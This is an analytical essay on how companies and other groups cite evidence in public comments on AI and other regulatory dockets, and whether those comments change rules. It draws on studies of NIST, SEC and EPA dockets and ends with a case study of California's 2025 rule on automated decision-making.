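| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

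Businesses cited less than every other kind of organization and relied heavily on websites. For every 100 websites, a business comment would be expected to cite about 32 government documents, 17 research articles and six legal sources. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what information capture predicts. Other groups were not scarce either, since businesses wrote only about a quarter of the comments.

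Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The ratios above for each kind of source come from its chart. In the text, universities cite research at 7.84 times the business rate, not 8.16, and government bodies cite government documents at 3.33 times the business rate, not 3.41. The numbers in the text match a model in the appendix, which covers 26 dockets instead of 40. The differences are too small to affect the main finding.

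Trade associations cite law about three times as often as businesses do. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor, in which companies write from experience and their associations make the legal case. This is plausible because a legal argument usually serves all of an association's members, who can share the cost of lawyers. It also fits the FDA docket on generative AI, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued from the statutory definition of a device. But the researchers didn't compare companies with the associations they belong to, so they can't tell whether anyone divided the work on purpose.

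### Who cites their own work

A company that mostly cites itself could give regulators a one-sided picture even if it sends them little material. Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter cited its own website or research by someone affiliated with it. More than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters, about 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations. This group consisted of 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

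Part of this concentration may come from organizations that comment often. But the rates also varied widely, even after the researchers accounted for a comment's length and total citations. Most organizations had rates between about a sixth of the typical rate for their type and nearly six times it. The researchers conclude that the risk of information capture comes from a small set of organizations, not from industry as a whole.

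Self-citation isn't necessarily suspicious, because a developer may be the only source for a fact about its own product. Anthropic, for example, told NIST how often Claude asks users for clarification. Nobody else can easily check such a fact, which is a problem for regulators.

The researchers looked separately at citations of research and at how many of these were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

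| Commenter | Research citations | Share to own research | Preprints among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1,146 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Businesses | 748 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Government bodies | 173 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Civil society groups | 1,302 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 443 | 1.6% | 28.6% |

Tran and colleagues report in a table that universities cited their own research more than twice as often as businesses did, but contradict this in their discussion by writing that businesses did so most often. More notably, 75 of the businesses' 117 citations of their own research were to preprints.

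The researchers present that figure as a subject for further study, and a few papers that companies cited repeatedly could account for much of it. Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research citations in the dockets, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how much each kind of commenter relied on them. About 44% of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Companies' research teams may have less reason than university staff to go through peer review.

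The table also covers only 792 of the 3,817 self-citations. Most of the rest probably led to organizations' own websites. The researchers warn that their method detects self-citation more reliably in research than on websites, which may make universities and government bodies appear to cite themselves more than businesses do.

### Comparisons with tobacco and food companies

Researchers have studied the evidence in comments for longer in public health, where companies had a clear interest in disputing the science. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined comments on whether the FDA should limit flavored e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely to rely on sources that had conflicts of interest and no peer review. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and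 Gilmore, 2014) assessed 74 sources that four tobacco companies had cited to the British government and judged them to be of poor quality.

The closest parallel to the AI results comes from a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* compares 21 industry submissions with 36 from health organizations. The health organizations cited an average of 9.6 peer-reviewed sources each, compared with 2.1 for industry. Peer-reviewed work made up 64% of the health organizations' sources and 37% of industry's. In the AI dockets, businesses also cited less research than universities and civil society groups, but the research they cited was about as likely to be peer reviewed.

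*Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) examined whether sources supported the claims in 26 submissions from food and drink industry associations to the World Health Organization. The submissions made 114 factual claims about regulation, and the researchers could identify a source for only 56 of them. The associations cited 39 different sources. Two thirds of these had industry funding or links, and 16 were peer reviewed. Only six claims rested on research that was both peer reviewed and independent, and all six misrepresented that research to some degree.

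One of these claims concerned a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California. An association of drinks makers told the WHO that people had consumed six fewer calories a day from taxed drinks but 32 more from untaxed ones. The numbers came from a study in which people reported what they drank. But the association left out the study's sales data, which showed that sales of sugary drinks had fallen by 9.6% and sales of water had risen by 15.6%.

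Tran and colleagues don't examine how commenters use their sources, so they would have counted a selective quotation as a citation of research like any other. The same problem can arise in AI filings. In a comment to NIST, Anthropic cited the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident but omitted the half that weakened its argument. Civil society groups and universities can quote selectively too, so their higher citation counts don't prove that their evidence was better.

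In the food study, Lauber and colleagues examined only industry submissions, which they list as a limitation, so the study could not compare industry with other commenters. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write that it found industry citing its own evidence more often than others did, and they therefore expected the same of businesses in the AI dockets. The lack of a difference there is thus less surprising than it appears.

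### What thin citation says about strategy

The results are good evidence against the claim that businesses in general fill AI dockets with technical literature. They are weaker evidence about the leading AI developers, because Tran and colleagues put all businesses in one group. A short letter from a small software vendor and a long filing from Google both count as business comments.

Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out part of Wagner's concern. An agency has to read the whole filing, so 50 pages from a company with few citations may burden the staff more than five pages from a professor with many. A technical argument can also be hard to follow even if it cites nothing.

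The researchers also removed comments shorter than two pages, secondary attachments and mass campaigns. The attachments probably matter little, because only 165 submissions had more than one and most of the extra files were duplicates or supplementary material such as news articles and research papers. Mass campaigns can matter more. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes an analysis of nearly 250,000 comments on the FDA's 2022 proposals to ban menthol cigarettes and flavored cigars. Form letters made up 97% of the comments on menthol, and about 46% of those letters contained text traceable to tobacco companies. In the example Tran and colleagues give from an AI docket, however, the near-identical letters came from artists who objected to AI companies' copyright requests.

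Websites account for 54% of all citations and are the greatest source of uncertainty. The researchers did not examine what the websites contained, and acknowledge that the content could be anything from technical reports to company blog posts. A system card on a developer's own site would probably count as a website, although it may contain test results that a regulator can't get anywhere else. Companies may therefore have supplied more technical evidence than the table suggests.

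Tran and colleagues go too far in describing businesses as "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. They didn't record which policies the commenters supported, and a campaign group can cite 50 varied sources that all favor the same policy. Their observation that industry calls for "evidence-based policymaking" but supplies little evidence in its comments is better supported, although they didn't check whether the companies that made this demand were the ones that cited little.

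A comment that cites few sources can still serve any of the three strategies. A company doesn't need a research article to ask for a definition that leaves out its own products or a test it already runs. Microsoft's request for a higher EU threshold for systemic risk would have had the same effect whether it cited no sources or 100. Under Carpenter's standard of proof, even a docket full of industry research would not establish capture without evidence that the research had moved policy away from the public interest.

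A company with an information advantage may also prefer to keep what it knows secret. Wagner lists secrecy as one way to raise other people's information costs, and a citation count would mostly miss it. A regulator may learn more from an unanswered question, such as the one on documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic both skipped in NIST's docket, than from the number of footnotes in a filing.

Companies can also give officials information before a docket opens. For the 90 air pollution rules, Wagner and colleagues found that industry had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with the EPA before the agency published its proposal, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really started its own work. AI developers have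 similar opportunities, since they meet officials privately and let CAISI test their models before release.

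## Whether comments change rules

Political scientists have argued for almost 30 years about whether written comments change federal rules, and whether businesses have more influence than other commenters. In 1998 Marissa Golden examined 11 rules from three agencies and found little sign of undue business influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business comments influenced the content of final rules while other comments did not. The influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. According to Tran and colleagues, later work with more data also found that businesses had disproportionate influence. The early results conflict less than they seem to, because 11 rules are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

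Researchers typically get results like these by recording whether each comment asks for more regulation or less, and whether the final rule is stricter or looser than the proposal. Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 5 days. Ten companies ask for 15 days, two charities ask for 2, and the final rule says 10. The researcher records a move toward less regulation and counts it as a success for the companies.

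This method can mislead in several ways. The agency may have extended the deadline while adding to the list of incidents developers must report, and a single score for the whole rule would not show this trade. It may also have chosen 10 days because of a court decision or White House pressure. The method is especially poor at detecting strategic requests. A definition that exempts one company's product but not its competitor's would count as less regulation. A company that asked for a stricter rule to burden its rivals would look like a supporter of the public interest.

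### Following each provision

Newer studies follow individual provisions, such as a deadline or a duty to keep records, from the proposal to the final rule. Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. About 13,700 proposed obligations disappeared, only about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules added about 6,700 new ones. Leahey concludes that the process works more like a filter than line-by-line editing.

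Other studies that tracked provisions similarly got very different results. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compiles 42.3 million comments and the related rules from 44 agencies. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings in detail and extracts proposed obligations from 29 of them.

| Study | Rules compared | Proposed provisions still recognizable in the final rule |
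|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs, 2016–2026 | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets, 2016–2026 | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings, 2010–2022 | 98% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each study treats rewritten sentences. Leahey's software splits an obligation into an actor, a verb such as "must", an action and an object, then looks for the same structure in the final rule. If an agency changes "the operator must inspect the equipment monthly" to "monthly inspections are the operator's responsibility", the software may record the obligation as removed, a limit Leahey acknowledges. Fan and Yao score how similar two passages are and count a provision as dropped only if the score is low. When they also required the match to be in the same numbered section, the share they classified as modified rose from 27% to 62%, because EPA often renumbers its rules.

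Leahey also found differences between agencies, with 57% of the Treasury's proposed obligations surviving, compared with 19% at the Interior Department. The headline figure of one third is therefore a poor guide to how often agencies abandon what they proposed. In both Fan and Yao's data and Spangher and colleagues', about half of proposed provisions survived unchanged, so comments could have influenced the other half.

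But a provision can change without anyone having commented on it. Fan and Yao used a language model to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%, and most of the obligations that EPA revised had received no comments.

EPA revised 69% of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The gap may reflect the comments' influence, or rules that attract many comments may change more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the result. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. EPA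 revised 62% of those with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter.

Fan and Yao think that forces such as White House review, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits drive most revisions. This is plausible, but their data probably understate companies' role. In their full collection of EPA comments, 57% consisted only of an attached file, which is how many organizations submit their views. They recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments for the detailed analysis. Companies may have written several pages about some of the obligations that apparently drew no comment, in PDFs whose text was not recovered.

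The researchers also had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization or an individual had sent it. Their main method suggested that organizations tend to dominate the discussion of obligations that EPA edits without changing what anyone has to do. Under a stricter method, organizations made up most of the commenters on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few to test the pattern. The study is therefore weak evidence about which commenters succeed, though it is good evidence that most changes have causes other than comments.

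### What happens to the comments an agency answers

An agency's citation of a comment doesn't show that the comment changed the rule. Fan and Yao describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love, *Hearing, not heeding*, that examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies must by law answer significant comments, so they cite many only to reject them.

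Spangher and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, using language models to classify agencies' replies. They found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with another 11%, and disagreed with 35%. Most of the remaining replies were acknowledgments or unclear. Both studies suggest that a comment important enough to get an answer succeeds, at least partly, about a third of the time.

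Agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording when they change a provision. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies had directly adopted the wording of 11% of the comments the researchers matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. These percentages overstate an ordinary commenter's chances because they leave out comments on provisions that never changed. Shared wording can also come from a common source, such as a statute that both the agency and the commenter quoted. The researchers checked 70 cases by hand and confirmed 80% of them.

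A commenter's success also depends on how much it asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, examined rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They granted more than half of the requests that only sought clearer language, but a significantly smaller share of requests for policy changes. Legal objections got the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. A company that files many requests for clarification can therefore have a high success rate without gaining much.

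### Company letters to the SEC

The best evidence that companies' comments change rules comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected over 6,600 letters on 25 corporate governance rules, which affect how much power shareholders have over a company's managers. The SEC proposed and finalized these rules between 2007 and 2023. The researchers used a language model to classify each letter as favoring managers or shareholders. More than 96% of the letters from public companies favored managers, compared with 23% of those from institutional investors and 8% of those from individuals.

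They then identified each material change between the proposal and the final rule, and the letters the SEC cited when explaining it. A change counted for a letter if it matched what the letter had asked for, and against it if it went the other way. On this measure, letters from public companies gained about 0.35 more changes each than letters from academics. Company letters also received 69% more citations. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for each letter's length and sophistication.

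Du and colleagues suspect that the SEC pays more attention to companies because they can afford to sue. Courts threw out SEC rules in 2011, 2023 and 2024 after such lawsuits. Companies also had more influence when their letters closely resembled those of trade associations or legal consultants.

This research design is stronger than one that compares overall directions, because it connects a particular letter to a particular change. But it still relies on the SEC's own account of its reasons. An agency that has already decided to soften a rule will want to cite letters that support the decision, and might have proposed a stricter rule than it wanted so it could appear to listen. Du and colleagues call this possibility "regulatory theater".

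Stock price movements make it less likely that the SEC had planned its retreat from the start. If investors had expected the SEC to retreat, the final rule should not have moved share prices much. In the three days around its release, companies whose letters the SEC had cited for a pro-management change did 0.72% worse than the market, while companies that had written similar letters without this success did 0.68% better. Investors therefore seem not to have expected the pro-management changes, and to have disliked them. But they would have been just as surprised if the SEC had softened a rule because its leadership had changed, so the price movements do not prove that the letters caused the change.

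Another study of the SEC, Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026), found less evidence that the sender's power matters. It examined comments by members of Congress on proposed SEC rules from 2010 to 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it did respond more to higher-quality comments. These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, since a member of Congress writing alone has less power to overturn a rule than a company with a good lawyer. Kinnard also measured responsiveness by citations, which Love found often come without a change to the text.

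### Mass campaigns

Advocacy groups can organize their supporters to send more comments than companies do, but sending more comments may not change a rule. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 campaigns that sent EPA identical or nearly identical comments between 2012 and 2016. EPA addressed the campaigns to a limited degree in its replies, but they had no corresponding effect on the substance of the rules.

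A campaign might still work indirectly by persuading an elected official to pressure the agency. *Policy Influence* treats this as a separate mechanism from direct effects on the agency's decision-makers. Its method is to identify coalitions of groups that lobbied together and check by hand, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted.

The EPA results fit the evidence of business influence well. A form letter shows an agency that many people care, which it probably knew already, while a company can explain what a rule would cost, point out problems in the wording and suggest replacement text. So the thousands of artists who wrote to the White House about copyright in 2025 had a harder task than you might expect from their numbers, although the government was only requesting information and had no rule to change.

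### Influence before the proposal

Comparing a proposed rule with the final rule can't detect influence on the proposal itself. Wagner and colleagues studied 90 air pollution rules and found that, before EPA proposed them, industry had about 120 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to keep a full record of such discussions or to give other groups equal access to them.

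A count of contacts is good evidence of unequal access but not of effect. One contact could be a long negotiation and another a short call about a pollution measurement, and EPA needs technical data that only the plants' operators have. Still, the imbalance is large enough to affect how we interpret the comments. A company that got what it wanted in the proposal has no reason to request a change, so it might send a short letter of support or nothing at all. A researcher who measured only changes made after the proposal would conclude that the company had no influence.

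AI companies can also shape a proposal without contacting anyone. For example, OMB's draft recommended model cards, which some developers were already publishing.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

The success rate of companies' comments is hard to interpret because agencies know roughly what companies will say, companies know roughly what agencies will accept, and both can act on those expectations.

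Suppose two agencies each want developers to report incidents within 15 days. One proposes 15 days, receives few objections and keeps the deadline. The other expects companies to complain whatever it proposes, so it starts with 5 days and concedes 15. The final rules are identical, but comparing proposals with final rules would suggest that business had no influence at the first agency and a great deal at the second. Wagner and colleagues considered whether EPA might have anticipated industry pressure in this way by issuing very strict early proposals.

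A commenter's success rate depends partly on which objections it chooses to submit. Suppose there are 100 possible objections to a rule, 20 with a 50% chance of success and 80 with a 5% chance. If a company's lawyers submit only the 20 stronger objections, they win about 10, a success rate of 50%. If an advocacy group submits all 100, it wins about 14, a success rate of 14%. The rates differ even though the agency treats each objection the same way regardless of who submits it.

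This bias could also run in the other direction. A company that may want to sue has to raise all its objections during the comment period, including hopeless ones, which lowers its success rate. The bias therefore probably varies in size and direction from rule to rule. Removing it would require something close to an experiment, in which chance decided who commented or which comments the agency read, and none of these studies had that.

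### How far the findings apply to AI

Almost all of this research concerns rules that agencies issued after notice and comment, while AI dockets have mostly produced reports, guidance and voluntary standards. If companies influence the SEC partly because it fears lawsuits, that advantage should be smaller at NTIA or NIST, which seldom make binding decisions that anyone could challenge in court.

On the other hand, an agency issues a request for information before it has settled on a draft, and Wagner and colleagues found that industry had by far the most contact with officials at that stage. Comments submitted then could have more effect than comments on a finished proposal. They are also fairer than private contacts, because anyone can submit one and read everyone else's. Neither expectation has been tested well on AI policy, since even Aaronson's study of NTIA did not trace individual commenters'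 requests into the agency's advice.

Draft guidance is easier to study because readers can compare it with later versions. OMB, for example, narrowed its definition of "rights-impacting" AI. This was a change in policy, and federal agencies grant requests for policy changes less often.

Older studies may also describe a process that agencies now use less. Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) discusses the current administration's efforts to avoid the usual procedure. It warns that even if courts eventually find these efforts unlawful, an agency may already have extended deadlines in ways that benefit some regulated industries. A company in one of those industries would not have needed to persuade anyone through public comments.

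### California's rule on automated decisions

California has produced one of the few binding rules on AI with a full public record of the proposal, the comments, the replies and the final text. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces the state's consumer privacy law, which directs it to regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The rule requires businesses that use ADMT for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The definition of ADMT determines which software the rule covers.

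The CPPA consulted well before it proposed a rule. Kelley Drye's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* notes that the agency invited preliminary comments in February 2023 and also approached interested groups directly. The agency published its *Proposed Text of Regulations* on November 22, 2024, and took comments until February 19, 2025. It issued a revised text that May, took comments again, and adopted the rule on July 24. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it.

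The draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, which meant that a person used the output as a key factor in a decision. The final rule covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

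Suppose a bank's software gives each loan applicant a score, and a loan officer relies mainly on the score but also reads the application. Under the draft, the software counted as ADMT because the score was a key factor. Under the final rule, it doesn't if the officer understands the score and can overrule it. If the officer approves whatever the software recommends without looking at anything else, the rule still covers the bank. OMB's "principal basis" test could apply in both cases, so California ended up with a narrower definition than the federal one.

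The CPPA made several other changes that helped businesses.

| Issue | Draft, November 2024 | Final rule, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Leaves these out |
| Behavioral advertising | Profiling people for it brought duties | Profiling for it no longer brings these duties |
| Training technology on personal data | Risk-assessment rules mentioned AI, deepfakes and generative models | Drops these references and adds a test of the business's intent |
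| Suppliers' duty to share facts for risk assessments | Extended to AI more generally | Covers only ADMT for significant decisions, and only facts the supplier has and its customer needs |
| Risk assessments | Businesses had to submit shortened versions to the CPPA | Businesses submit basic information and hand over full reports on request |

But one change made the rules stricter for businesses. The CPPA removed an exception in the draft that would have let a business refuse an opt-out if it used the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety.

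### Who asked for the narrower definition

Many business groups had objected to the draft. NetChoice (2025), an association of online companies, called the definition too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the proposals conflicted with rights and exemptions in existing law. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech, Advertisers Fight California Privacy Rule Proposal* (2025) reported growing opposition from technology and advertising associations, and said the draft would upend the advertising models of Google and Meta.

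The Future of Privacy Forum asked the CPPA to clarify "substantially facilitate" to give businesses more certainty and focus the rule on the highest risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates Cyber Risk ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025), thought the definition was already too limited and urged improvements.

The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says that the agency changed the definition "in response to public comments" that had recommended narrowing it to match other jurisdictions more closely. The agency also wanted to make the rule simpler for businesses to follow "at this time", and said it might revisit the definition later. The new wording and the official reason both match what the commenters requested, which is better evidence of influence than any federal AI docket provides.

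Businesses didn't get everything they asked for. In the second round of comments, some commenters wanted the rule to cover only fully automated systems, or only machine learning that makes final decisions. The CPPA refused in its replies (*FSOR Appendix B*), pointing out that the law does not limit it to "solely" automated decisions. It also refused to exempt the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, because that software would be covered only if it made a significant decision without human involvement.

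The CPPA also rejected requests from the other side. Critics warned that companies would add a token human reviewer to avoid the rule, as they said businesses had done with a New York City law on hiring software. They asked the CPPA to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that anyone who properly analyzes the output must already have both. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but the rule sets no minimum time per decision, so it would be hard to prove that a reviewer with 200 applications a day had not analyzed each one.

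Only one small request in this part of the record led the CPPA to change the definition again. Commenters worried that the words "ADMT includes profiling" might cover profiling that led to no decision. The CPPA said its text was already clear but added words to confirm that such profiling was not covered. This is the sort of clarification that agencies elsewhere grant most often.

The narrower definition helps businesses that use decision software and companies that sell tools for human reviewers. In the second round of comments, BSA, the software trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, thanked the CPPA for the change and asked it to keep the new wording. That letter came too late to have caused the change, but it confirms which companies liked it. A wish to burden competitors is a poor explanation, since any company with a suitable reviewer can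 avoid the rule. Companies whose main selling point is that no person has to be involved, such as online lenders that make instant decisions, gain the least.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that the right to opt out now appeared to apply only to decisions in which technology fully replaces a person's judgment. Its main point is right, because an applicant may have no right to opt out even when a score largely determines the decision. But it slightly overstates the change, because a reviewer who doesn't analyze the output doesn't count as human involvement.

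### Pressure outside the comments

The CPPA also had political reasons to retreat. According to National Law Review, Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to be careful not to stifle the AI industry. Eighteen California legislators also criticized the proposals in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), dated February 19, the last day for comments. The CPPA could hardly ignore them, since it depends on the legislature for its budget and powers.

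The agency credited public comments in its statement, and it may well have found the companies' arguments convincing. But admitting that it had given way to the governor would also have been awkward. The record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the companies and the politicians wanted much the same thing at the same time.

Industry also had a part in the legislators' letter. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce drafted the letter, and that the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this. The Chamber declined to say whether it played any role. The letter was on the legislature's stationery, so a researcher who sorted the docket by signature would have counted it as a comment from elected officials.
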